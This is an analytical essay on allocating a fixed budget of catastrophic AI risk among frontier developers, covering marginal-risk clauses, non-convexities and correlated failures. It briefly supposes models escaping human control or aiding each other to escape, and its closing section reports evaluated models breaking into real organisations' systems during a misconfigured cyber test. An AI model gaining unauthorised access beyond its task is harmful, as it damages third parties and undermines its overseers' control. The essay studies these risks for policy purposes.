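These conditions may soon matter. In November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the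 company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already met the threshold.

OpenAI's clause has probably survived the company's safety changes of August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described stricter monitoring, alignment work and security, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause. The document did not mention risk relative to competitors. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

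### Restraint that hands ground to a rival

The best argument for the test is that restraint by one company can do more harm than good. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Society then loses the benefits of the careful company's models without lowering total risk.

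Suppose a careful company creates 10 units of risk by serving its customers, and then withdraws. If half of the customers move to a rival that creates twice as much risk per customer, the rival's risk rises by 10 units. Total risk stays the same, and the other half of the customers lose the service. If more than half move, total risk rises. Withdrawal reduces risk only if the share of customers who move, multiplied by the ratio of the rival's risk per customer to the careful company's, is less than one. This calculation leaves out any change in the speed of the rival's research.

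Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and attract employees who prefer responsible employers, which puts pressure on rivals to become more responsible. If he is right, the company's marginal risk is negative. He admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safety benefits outweigh the acceleration, and Amodei has an obvious interest in concluding that they do.

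His argument supports staying in business much better than it supports lowering safeguards. In the example, the company helps by staying because its service is half as dangerous as the rival's. If it matched the rival's safeguards to keep its customers, it would create 20 units of risk instead of 10, and staying would no longer reduce the risk to anyone.

Williams and colleagues argue that, for deliberate misuse, lowering safeguards would leave total risk unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's less guarded model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker might stick with a famous model because he hasn't heard that an obscure one would help him more.

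The conditions are even harder to meet for accidents. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice harms its own users whatever other chatbots do, so each company that drops its safeguards exposes more people. Similarly, if one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could roughly double the danger, and the two might also help each other escape. The case for relaxing safeguards is therefore strongest for misuse where an equally capable, unguarded model is already easy to find and use.

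Even then, a company has to know what its rival's model can do and what safeguards it has. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may not notice others. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold. A company under commercial pressure also has a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

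### Krueger's objections

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger attacked the whole idea in 2026. His moral objection is that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own. He imagines a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers would not be justified in carrying on just because another laboratory was equally careless.

Courts sometimes take the same view. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, because the other four also failed to protect him. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

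One reply to Krueger was that people who build advanced AI for the sake of safety do not defend their work by saying that it adds little harm. They believe, as Amodei does, that it improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising marginal risk as an established concept in AI policy, regardless of what particular people believe about their own work. The reply justifies a developer that lowers total risk. But a developer that raises it slightly also passes the marginal-risk test, and needs a different justification.

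By Krueger's count, there are only three to ten leading developers, so a simple estimate puts each one's share of the total risk at between a tenth and a third. Dividing an intolerable chance of human extinction by ten doesn't make it tolerable. A critic pointed out that a developer can add far less than an equal share, because if the risk is already very high, catastrophe will probably happen with or without one more company. Krueger accepted the correction, but it hardly helps the test, since a newcomer would pass most easily when the world is already in the greatest danger.

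Krueger also objects that small steps accumulate. A company whose next model would add too much risk can reach the same point through a series of smaller releases, each of which looks acceptable. Companies also do this at the same time, so if ten of them each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. Krueger notes that one could limit how fast a developer may add risk, but says he has seen nobody propose it. The AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month for each company partly does this, but it doesn't account for how many companies are adding risk.

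Williams and colleagues worry about the same slow accumulation. They also warn that it could happen faster if one company abandons its safeguards and several others lower theirs at once to keep up. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process, but the least careful company would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes the openness of Anthropic's earlier clause but calls it "a relaxation of commitments rather than improving mitigation". He proposes a public registry in which companies would file in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. A regulator could use these filings to spot a chain of relaxations before it began.

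### Six releases that pass

Unlike the equimarginal rule, the marginal-risk test has no fixed total of risk, and a company can apply it without considering benefits. Anthropic's policy does require the company to explain why benefits justify the risks, but not to compare those benefits with what another developer could achieve with the same risk.

The earlier example shows how much this matters. Developers A, B and C hold 80, 20 and 5 units, which use up the whole of R, and the shadow price λ is about 0.22 per unit. Now suppose that they drop the limit and adopt a marginal-risk test instead, under which a release may go ahead if it adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. The 5% is invented, because the companies' policies use words such as "small" and "meaningfully". Six releases follow, each worth 0.2 in benefit:

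| Release | Developer | Risk added | Increase on existing risk | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 5 | 4.8% | 110 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 4.5% | 115 |
| 3 | A | 5 | 4.3% | 120 |
| 4 | C | 6 | 5.0% | 126 |
| 5 | B | 6 | 4.8% | 132 |
| 6 | A | 6 | 4.5% | 138 |

Every release passes, and the total ends 31% above the old limit. The first addition of 5 units counts as 4.8%, but the third counts as only 4.3% because the first two raised the baseline. The permitted step also grows as total risk grows. If developers always added the full 5%, total risk would double within fifteen releases, and each step could then be twice as large as at the start.

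The six releases bring 1.2 of benefit for 33 units of risk, or less than 0.04 per unit. With λ at 0.22, the equimarginal rule would have rejected all of them. Suppose A also has a drug-discovery model that would add 8 units to the original 105 and bring a benefit of 5. The marginal-risk test rejects it because 8 units is an increase of 7.6%. The equimarginal rule would allow it and cut a total of 8 units from existing uses. Those uses would lose about 1.8 of benefit, leaving society with a net gain of 3.2. A could still pass the marginal-risk test by releasing the drug-discovery model in two halves of 4 units each.

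A fixed baseline would help somewhat. If the developers measured every addition against the original 105 units, each developer's second release would fail, because it would bring that developer's additions to 11 units, or 10.5%. But the three first releases would still pass, raising the total to 120. To keep the total from creeping upward, somebody has to both fix the baseline and count all the developers' additions together.

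### Charging each addition to a total

Doing both would set a binding total and so reconcile the test with the equimarginal rule. A regulator would fix R and charge every release for the risk it adds, whoever makes it. A developer that wanted to exceed its allowance would have to obtain units from another use where they were less valuable. Marginal risk would then help determine the size of the charge and could no longer justify charging nothing.

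If the regulator charged only for increases in the total risk, then in the terrorist example it would charge the company that released the first unguarded model for the whole danger and not charge the second company at all. If the first company later withdrew its model, the danger would remain, so the regulator would have to transfer the charge to the second company.

A binding total would also remove much of the reason for the test. If a careful company withdrew, its rival would have to obtain the units before taking over the customers and the extra risk. But this works only for rivals that the limit covers. If developers in other countries create 60 of the 105 units, the regulator can divide only the remaining 45 at home. If they create more than 105, no domestic allocation can meet the total, and Anthropic's argument about pausing alone again applies in full.

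In practice, both companies have acted more cautiously than their competitor clauses require, and both have asked for common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance.

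On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, partly so that careful developers would not lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They did not say who would enforce the limits, which would cap what each model can do rather than the combined risk from all models.

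## Thresholds, all-or-nothing choices and increasing returns

A regulator that counts the risk of every release against a fixed total still has to decide who gets the units. Equalizing marginal returns is a safe guide only if returns diminish, as assumed in the derivation. That assumption could fail in AI development if returns increase, if a capability brings benefits only once a developer reaches a certain level, or if a project must be done in full or not at all. Economists call such cases non-convexities. In the invented examples below, R is 100 units, and a unit is still a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

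### Returns that grow

Suppose two identical uses share 100 units of risk, and each has a benefit curve of r²/100, where r is the number of units it gets. The slope is r/50, so each unit is worth more than the one before. If each use gets 50 units, both slopes equal 1 and the equal-margin condition holds. The total benefit is then 50, whereas giving all 100 units to one use yields 100.

The equal split is the worst way to use up the 100 units. Moving x units from one use to the other changes the total to 50 + x²/50, so a move in either direction raises it. The first unit moved adds only 0.02, which a regulator could easily miss, but each further unit adds more than the last.

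If the starting allocation is unequal, moving risk toward the use with the higher marginal benefit can favor the wrong use. Suppose the second use has a benefit curve of r²/80, which makes it better than the first at every level of risk, but the first already holds 60 of the 100 units. The first use then has a slope of 1.2 and the second a slope of 1.0. A regulator who kept moving units toward the higher slope would end up giving all 100 to the first use, for a benefit of 100 instead of 125.

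A tax at the shadow price also fails. When one of the identical uses gets all 100 units, losing a unit reduces the benefit by about 2, so the shadow price is about 2. A developer taxed at 2 per unit would owe 200 for a benefit of 100, so it would give up the use altogether.

AI could have increasing returns if most of the danger arrives with the first deployment. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that define it), anyone with enough computing power can run it. Nobody can recall the weights, and a terrorist needs only one copy. The next million ordinary users then add benefit but hardly any risk.

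Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume something similar in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, an unreviewed economics preprint that models two competing AI firms. The hazard is zero while the more capable firm stays below a safety threshold. Past the threshold, the hazard may jump, and then each further equal step in capability adds no more hazard than the one before. One curve that fits these assumptions sets the risk over a given period, r, at ten times the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the benefit equals that distance, the benefit is r²/100. The firms' profits in the model grow exponentially with capability, which would make the curve of benefit against risk bend upward even more sharply.

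Other assumptions suggest diminishing returns. If harm comes mainly from customers' mistakes and misuse, every new customer adds risk as well as benefit. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's scenario, most of the hazard comes at the end, so later steps add far more risk than earlier ones. Without measured benefit curves, a regulator can't assume either increasing or diminishing returns.

### Room for one across the line

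When there is a capability threshold, a developer's benefit stays flat as its risk increases, then jumps once it reaches the threshold. Suppose two identical developers each earn 10 without taking any risk. Either could earn 50 by reaching a certain level of capability, such as an AI that can design drugs on its own, but doing so requires 80 units of risk. If the total risk allowed, R, is 100, only one developer can reach that level, and together they earn 50 + 10 = 60. If each is given 50 units of risk instead, neither reaches it and they earn 20 in total.

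At equal shares, one more unit would bring neither developer any benefit, so the equal-margin condition holds with a shadow price of zero. A regulator who looked only at margins would conclude that permission to take risk was worthless, although moving 30 units from one developer to the other would triple the total benefit. A uniform ceiling doesn't help either. Any ceiling below 80 stops both developers from crossing the threshold, and a ceiling of 80 or more lets both cross, which takes total risk to 160.

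The example supports having a single frontier project, whether a public laboratory, a joint venture or one licensed company. The argument depends heavily on how much risk a second crossing would add. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the more capable firm, so a second firm could catch up without adding any risk. Licensing only one developer would then give up a benefit of 40 without reducing the risk.

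The figure of 50 also holds only if a monopoly would deliver as much benefit as a company with a rival. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. The figure also excludes the danger of giving one organisation sole control of the most capable AI. The lost benefit and added danger could easily outweigh the gain of 40 in the example.

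Even if a single project is best, the regulator has to favour one of two developers with no relevant differences. A coin toss would at least give them equal chances, and each could expect 30, three times what it earns under equal shares. Alternatively, the winner could pay the loser 20, which would leave both with 30 for certain. In an auction, each would bid up to 40 for the right to cross the threshold, so both might end up with 10 while the public collected 40.

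These solutions suit companies better than countries. If one developer is American and the other Chinese, neither government is likely to stake its security on a coin toss, and money may not make up for losing. The COSPAR quotas for Mars avoided this problem because each mission's risk was small compared with a country's share, so both superpowers could fly missions under equal quotas.

### Three projects that no price can sort

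Suppose R is 100 units and must be divided among three projects, each of which is approved whole or not at all. Project X carries 60 units of risk and brings a benefit of 30, while Y and Z each carry 50 units and bring 24. X has the highest ratio of benefit to risk, 0.50 against 0.48, so a regulator who ranks projects by ratio approves X first. The remaining 40 units are too few for Y or Z, so the total benefit is 30. Approving Y and Z instead uses all 100 units and brings a total benefit of 48.

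No price of risk λ leads developers to that choice. Y and Z go ahead only if 50λ is no more than 24, so λ can be at most 0.48. X stays out only if 60λ is at least 30, so λ must be at least 0.50.

| Projects that go ahead | Risk | Benefit | Prices that select them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 or more |
| Y or Z alone | 50 | 24 | No price |
| X alone | 60 | 30 | 0.48 to 0.50 |
| Y and Z | 100 | 48 | No price |
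| X with Y or Z | 110 | 54 | Only 0.48 |
| All three | 160 | 78 | 0.48 or less |

Prices are still useful here, because they never select a wasteful combination. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, proved that whatever a price selects is the best choice for the amount of the resource it uses. His theorem does not require concave curves, or even continuous ones. To prove it, let plan p maximise benefit minus λ times risk. Then for any other plan q,

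B(p) − λr(p) ≥ B(q) − λr(q),

which rearranges to

B(p) ≥ B(q) + λ(r(p) − r(q)).

If q uses no more risk than p, the last term cannot be negative, so q cannot bring more benefit than p. In the example, X is therefore the best use of 60 units, and X and Y together are a best use of 110 units.

Prices cannot produce every total risk. As the price falls past 0.48, the risk jumps from 60 to 110 or 160 and never equals 100. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, note that many practical problems have no suitable price. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution*, a 1968 letter on yes-or-no choices, likewise shows that prices produce an optimum only when it is an extreme point, or corner, of a convex set.

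The gap can be seen on a graph that plots each combination's risk along the bottom and its benefit up the side, with a straight line from X alone to X with Y. At 100 units of risk, the line has a height of 49.2, and the point for Y and Z lies below it, at 48. By Everett's inequality, no plan within R can bring a benefit of more than 49.2, so a regulator who has found Y and Z could gain at most another 1.2 by searching further.

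Everett called his method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true one. *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, a 1965 letter, disputed the label for simple problems in which only the benefit side is non-convex. A price gives immediate answers to such problems, but according to the letter there is no apparent way to combine them into a reasonable approximation.

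The two uses with curves of r²/100 illustrate the complaint. Suppose neither can take more than 100 units. Both take 100 at any price below 1 and nothing at any price above 1. If R is 150, the best plan gives one use 100 units and the other 50, for a benefit of 125, but no price leads to a total between 100 and 200.

Brooks and Geoffrion also describe closing the gap by choosing between plans at random. The regulator could approve X and then approve Y with 80% probability. The expected risk is 60 + 0.8 × 50 = 100, and the expected benefit is 49.2, the most that any plan could achieve. This wouldn't work for most resources, since a builder who needs 110 tonnes of steel can't build with an average of 100. But R is itself a probability, so the overall chance of catastrophe before the draw is exactly 100 in a million, and someone who cares only about that chance has no reason to object.

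After the draw, however, society faces 110 units of risk four times out of five, so a regulator that had promised never to permit more than 100 would usually break its promise. The best lottery for the two developers at the capability threshold is more alarming, because it lets both cross one time in four, for a total of 160. Whether such lotteries are acceptable depends on whether R limits the expected risk before the draw or the risk people face after it.

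### Large numbers of small uses

Gaps like these shrink when uses are small and numerous. Suppose the activity of the two developers at the threshold is split among ten smaller ones, while R stays at 100. Each earns 2 at no risk or 10 by crossing, which uses 16 units of risk. Six can then cross, for a total benefit of 68. If developers could cross by fractions, the total would be 70 however many there were.

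| Developers | Risk each needs to cross | Number that can cross | Total benefit | Shortfall from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 60 | 14% |
| 3 | 53.3 | 1 | 46.7 | 33% |
| 6 | 26.7 | 3 | 60 | 14% |
| 10 | 16 | 6 | 68 | 3% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 125 | 70 | 0% |

The shortfall comes from leftover risk that is too small for another crossing. This leftover is always less than the risk of one crossing, so the shortfall is trivial when each crossing's risk is tiny.

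A theorem by the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman generalizes this. Each use offers a set of possible pairs of risk and benefit, which may have holes. Reaching any point in the filled-in version of the combined set requires placing at most two uses in their own holes, however many uses there are. The limit is two because the pairs have two dimensions. Starr's encyclopedia entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem* explains that the holes in the combined set therefore become small relative to the number of sets.

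Starr (1969), in *Quasi-Equilibria in Markets with Non-Convex Preferences*, used the Shapley-Folkman theorem to show that a market whose traders have non-convex preferences still comes close to balancing supply and demand. The size of the mismatch has a limit that does not depend on the number of traders, so it hardly matters in a large market.

Frontier AI is not a large market in this sense. Krueger counts three to ten leading developers. With three, the loss in the example is a third of the attainable benefit. With ten, it is only 3%, but that is partly because R happens to be 100. If R were 95, only five of the ten could cross the threshold, and the loss would be 11%.

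The size of the largest step relative to R matters more than the number of developers. If one training run took most of R, thousands of minor deployments would help little unless they could make good use of what remained. In the two-developer case, 20 units remain after one developer crosses the threshold. If ordinary products could turn those into 9 units of benefit, the total benefit would reach 69.

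### Harm that bends the curve

Harm to others, which economists call a detrimental externality, can create non-convexities even if every company has diminishing returns of its own. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that markets could handle such harm if people could trade the right to cause it. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, found a flaw in this idea. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, traces the flaw to the victim's option of shutting down.

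A hypothetical laundry earns 10 a day in clean air and loses 1 for each unit of smoke, until it closes at 10 units. After that, more smoke costs the owner nothing. If the owner can sell smoke rights to a factory at 0.50 each, selling ten brings in only 5, less than the lost profit of 10. But the owner could close the laundry and sell a thousand rights for 500, or a million for 500,000. No price balances supply and demand, because the owner wants to sell without limit at any price above zero, and at a price of zero the factory wants more rights than the owner will supply.

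Boyd and Conley (1997) replied in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution* that the problem comes from the structure of Arrow's markets, not from externalities as such. Air and water can absorb only so much waste, so nobody could sell unlimited rights to pollute them. Murty accepts this for limited resources such as clean air, but argues that Starrett's problem remains for harms that firms can keep producing. A fixed risk total seems to provide the limit Boyd and Conley want, because nobody can sell a million units of risk if only 100 exist.

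A limit does not remove the flat stretch in the victim's losses, though. If the factory holds 8 smoke permits and sells them at 0.40 each, the laundry's owner will pay 3.20 for all of them and regain 8 of profit. If the factory holds 30, buying them all would cost 12 and regain only 10, so the owner buys none and the smoke stays. Crone (1983), in *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution*, argues more generally that when victims can trade permits, the market may have no unique equilibrium and the outcome depends on how many permits the government issues. A scheme that let charities or insurers buy up permits for AI risk could have the same weakness.

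The probability of catastrophe also flattens as cumulative hazard rises, because people can lose everything only once. Raising the cumulative hazard from 0 to 0.1 adds 9.5 percentage points to the probability, but raising it from 2 to 2.1 adds only 1.3. This effect is negligible when a regulator divides a total of 100 in a million, but it could matter at the 40% or 75% probabilities in the AI Futures Project's scenario. A society that set R by comparing the shadow price with the harm from one more unit of risk might find them equal at both a low total and a disastrously high one, where another unit adds little expected harm because catastrophe is already likely.

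In 1972, William Baumol and David Bradford extended the problem from single firms to the whole economy. As Murty recounts, they showed that strong enough harm can make the economy's set of possibilities non-convex. A tax on the harm would still equalise margins, but a nearby allocation might be better than the resulting one.

Suppose 100 units of computing power can run either AI agents or online banks, and each unit produces a value of 1 in either use. Each unit used for agents also causes break-ins that destroy 1% of the banks' value. An even split yields 50 from the agents and 25 from the banks, or 75 in total. The margins are equal there, because moving one more unit to agents adds 1 to their value and reduces the banks' value by 1. Giving all the computing power to either activity yields 100. Even if each unit of agents destroyed only 0.1% of the banks' value, the even split would still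 be the worst one, at 97.5. The same problem can arise in dividing R if allowing one use more risk means it does more damage to what the others produce.

Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, add that society may have to choose among many local optima, each better than anything near it. Prices and taxes can move an economy between points, but they can't change which points are possible, and they may push it away from the best one. Better security at the banks could change which points are possible, since the two activities would no longer conflict if the agents could not break in.

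### Comparing whole plans

When marginal comparisons are unreliable, a regulator can compare the total benefit of complete plans instead. The small number of frontier developers makes this easy. Three yes-or-no projects have 8 combinations, and ten have 1,024, which a computer can check instantly. But with so few developers, the regulator can't rely on Starr's result that the problems caused by all-or-nothing choices become relatively small in large markets.

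The information needed to compare whole plans is harder to get. A regulator checking a margin needs to know only what one more unit would achieve near the present allocation, but here it has to estimate what each developer would achieve at 0, 50, 80 or 100 units, including at levels of capability that nobody has reached. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so the estimates for distant plans would probably be little better than guesses.

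The regulator also could not carry out its plan with a price alone. At a price of 0.50 per unit, both developers at the threshold are indifferent between crossing it and staying put, so the regulator has to tell them which one may cross. Murty proposes using quantities as well as prices in economies with externalities, and shows that this mechanism can reach efficient outcomes despite non-convexities. An AI regulator could similarly assign the few large steps directly and put a price on the rest of R.

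### Dividing a large step

Some large choices can be broken into stages. Suppose each of the two developers can approach the capability level in two steps of 40 units. The first step, a limited version for hospitals, brings 25 of the extra 40 in benefit, and the second brings the other 15. With R at 100, both developers can take the first step. Each then produces a benefit of 35, for a total of 70, compared with 60 when one developer takes both steps. Returns now diminish from one step to the next, and the regulator no longer has to treat two equal developers differently.

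If the entire benefit arrives at the end, dividing a project into stages can still help by revealing the danger early. Suppose the first stage adds 20 units of risk and shows whether the rest will add 20 or 100, with equal probability. A developer that commits to the whole project takes an expected risk of 80. One that stops on bad news takes an expected risk of 30 and finishes half the time. Two developers could both start and stop on bad news, and their combined risk would never exceed 80 units. The expected total benefit would be 60, the same as from licensing one developer to finish regardless, but the expected risk would be 60 instead of 80.

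Splitting a project into stages makes it tempting to continue. A developer that has taken 60 of its 80 units of risk needs only 20 more to gain all 40 of benefit, or 2 per unit. If each further unit of risk must bring at least 0.50 of benefit, the developer would want to finish even if new tests raised the estimated risk of the last stage to 75 units, for a total of 135. It is right to ignore risk already taken when deciding whether to continue, so only a firm limit of 100 units would stop it, after it had taken 60 units of risk for no benefit.

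Working in stages may also put the pauses in the wrong place. If the hazard jumps at the safety threshold, as Fudenberg and Koh allow, the first small step past it could create most of the danger. Pausing to test after that step would use up more of R each month, because in their model existing capabilities keep generating risk until safety research catches up. In that case, the long pause for testing should come just before the threshold, which requires knowing roughly where it is.

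## Whether the risks of different developers add up

The examples so far have mostly added the developers' risks together. This is nearly exact for small independent risks, but less accurate for risks as large as the 40% or 75% in the AI Futures Project's scenario. It can be badly wrong if developers share a flaw that would make them all fail at once. To see how much of the total each developer uses up, suppose for now that no developer's risk depends on what the others do.

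### Independent failures

Write pᵢ for the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe in the stated period. If the failures are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is the product of the separate chances, so the total is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Two developers that each carry a 30% risk create a total risk of 51%, because the simple sum of 60% double-counts the 9% of cases in which both fail.

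A small increase in pᵢ matters only if every other developer avoids catastrophe. The probability of that is (1 − P)/(1 − pᵢ). Putting P in place of the simple sum in the earlier derivation gives, for every developer that receives some risk,

Bᵢ′(pᵢ) = λ(1 − P)/(1 − pᵢ),

which rearranges to

(1 − pᵢ)Bᵢ′(pᵢ) = λ(1 − P).

The right-hand side is the same for every developer, so the best division equalises (1 − pᵢ)Bᵢ′(pᵢ) instead of Bᵢ′(pᵢ). The left-hand side is the marginal benefit of developer i's cumulative hazard, hᵢ = −ln(1 − pᵢ), because a small increase in hᵢ raises pᵢ by (1 − pᵢ) times as much. The old rule therefore still holds, with hazard in place of probability.

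Overlap between the risks might seem to create another non-convexity, since each further unit of hazard adds less to P than the one before. That flattening can cause trouble when a society chooses R, but it doesn't affect the division of a fixed R. In terms of hazard, the limit is

h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ ≤ −ln(1 − R).

Because −ln(1 − p) curves upward, a plan halfway between two permitted plans never has more hazard than their average, so it is also permitted, and the allowed set is convex. With R at 40%, one plan could give all 40% to developer A and another could give it all to B. The plan halfway between them gives each developer 20%, for a total of 36%, and both could go up to 22.5% before reaching the limit. If the benefit curves are concave, the best division is still the one where marginal benefit per unit of hazard is equal across developers.

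The correction is usually small. Suppose A and B have benefit curves 2√p and √p, and R is 40%. Equalising the uncorrected slopes gives A 34.4% and B 8.6%, and the corrected rule gives them 31.3% and 12.7%. Total benefit rises by less than 1%. The corrected rule allows B more risk because A causes a catastrophe in almost a third of cases whatever B does, so B's extra risk adds less to the total.

### A flaw that everyone shares

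Now suppose every developer uses the same training method, which has a hidden flaw of unknown severity. A developer fails if its safeguards can't handle the flaw. Whenever one developer fails, every developer with weaker safeguards fails too, so the total risk is the largest pᵢ.

One developer's risk then uses up none of another's. The single limit on the sum becomes a separate limit, pᵢ ≤ R, for each developer, and the best plan allows every developer the full R (or less, if it has no use for that much). Raising R slightly lets all of them take more risk at once. The shadow price is therefore the sum of their marginal benefits:

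B₁′(R) + B₂′(R) + … + Bₙ′(R) = λ.

The economist Paul Samuelson derived a condition of this form for public goods, such as street lighting, which one person can use without leaving less for others. A town should add lights until the sum of the residents' marginal benefits equals the cost of one more light. Here the permitted level of risk corresponds to the amount of lighting.

Under this condition, the developers' marginal benefits need not be equal. In the three-use example, A, B and C could each take 105 units, and total benefit would be 71.73 instead of 46.96. Their last units would be worth 0.195, 0.098 and 0.049, respectively. If a regulator responded to this gap by moving a unit from C to A, total risk would rise to 106 and C would lose 0.049 of benefit. Trading permits between developers would do the same damage. A uniform ceiling is the best possible rule when the risks are fully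 common, although it forgoes 12% of the attainable benefit when they add up.

The best total R also rises, from about 0.6 of a unit to about 1.4, if harm is $3 billion per unit, as before, and benefits are measured in billions of dollars.

Real developers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of each developer's risk comes from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes. For small risks, the total is then half of the largest risk plus half of the sum. The table shows how the best division of 105 units changes:

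| Share of risk that is common | A | B | C | Total benefit | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 5 | 46.96 | 0.224 |
| Half | 64.6 | 64.6 | 16.2 | 52.25 | 0.249 |
| All | 105 | 105 | 105 | 71.73 | 0.342 |

In the middle row, A's last unit is worth 0.249, twice as much as B's or C's, because giving A another unit would raise both the largest risk and the sum, whereas taking one from B or C would lower only the sum. B's allowance grows until it matches A's, because beyond that point B would also raise the largest risk.

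If a regulator treats independent risks as fully common and allows each developer 105 units, the total reaches 315, three times the limit. If it instead treats common risks as independent, the total is only 80, and society forgoes about a third of the attainable benefit. The sum of the developers' risks is never below the true total, however their failures are related. A regulator that can't tell how much risk is common can therefore stay within its limit by capping that sum, provided that the estimates for each developer are right.

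*CENTRY* likewise adds the risks within a single system without claiming that their sources are independent. Engineers often also check for independence. *Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an unsigned web page on applying such methods to AI safety, cites the automotive standard ISO 26262, whose rules for splitting a safety requirement among components come with a check that the components are independent.

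Common-cause risk can also make a catastrophe more damaging, which the total P doesn't measure. It lowers the chance of at least one failure but doesn't change the expected number of developers that fail, which is 0.03 if three developers each have a 1% risk. Independent failures mostly happen one at a time, whereas a shared flaw makes all three developers fail together. That makes no difference if one failure would kill everyone. In a lesser catastrophe, such as a long collapse of computer networks, three failures at once could do far more damage than three spread over several years, and no unaffected developer would be left to help with the repairs.

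### Between 17 and 42 percent

The effect is large at the ceiling of 1% a month that the AI Futures Project offers as an example. Three companies running at that ceiling for 18 months would have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe if their risks were independent, 30% if half of each company's hazard were common, and 17% if the risks were fully common. All three figures compound the monthly risk over the 18 months.

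| Share of hazard that is common | Three companies at 1% a month | Six companies at 1% a month | Monthly ceiling that holds three companies to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 66% | 0.94% |
| Half | 30% | 47% | 1.4% |
| All | 17% | 17% | 2.8% |

The AI Futures Project's step from a 40% total risk to a ceiling of 1% a month fits independent risks. If its assessors agreed on 40% but thought the companies would all fail for the same reason, the same arithmetic would justify a ceiling almost three times as high, because the number of companies doesn't matter when their risks are fully common.

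The total risk could exceed 42% if the companies' failures were mutually exclusive. Suppose that two companies rely on opposite answers to a scientific question about how to control AI, and a wrong answer is fatal. Exactly one of them will fail, so the total risk is the sum of their separate risks. For three companies at 16.5% each over the 18 months, mutually exclusive failures would give the upper bound of about 50%. Such failures are probably rare. Krueger, the critic of the marginal-risk test, expects the developers' risks to be correlated because they all build on similar technology.

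Companies could also deliberately increase the share of their risk that is common to all of them. The AI Futures Project would have them publish most of their safety research, which could lead them to adopt the same methods. Suppose three companies using different methods have independent risks of 1% each, and a shared method would raise each company's risk to 2% but make them fail either all together or not at all. The chance of at least one failure would fall from about 3% to 2%, even though each company had become more dangerous. A ceiling of 1% on each company would forbid the change. Forbidding it would be a mistake if the risk were extinction, but might be justified for a smaller disaster because of the damage from three simultaneous failures.

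### One evaluator and four developers

Events in 2026 gave some evidence that the risks of different developers have common causes. Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased AI models by asking them to break into simulated networks. During its tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

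Anthropic disclosed its break-ins first, on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems. OpenAI followed on 4 August with *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). Three days later, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) described Meta's case alongside the other two. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May.

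Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one issue in one test scenario. Its engineers invented a name for the target company without noticing that it matched a real web domain, and the test machines were unintentionally connected to the internet. Some models then attacked the real domain, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Its security was so poor that most leading models could easily break in. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

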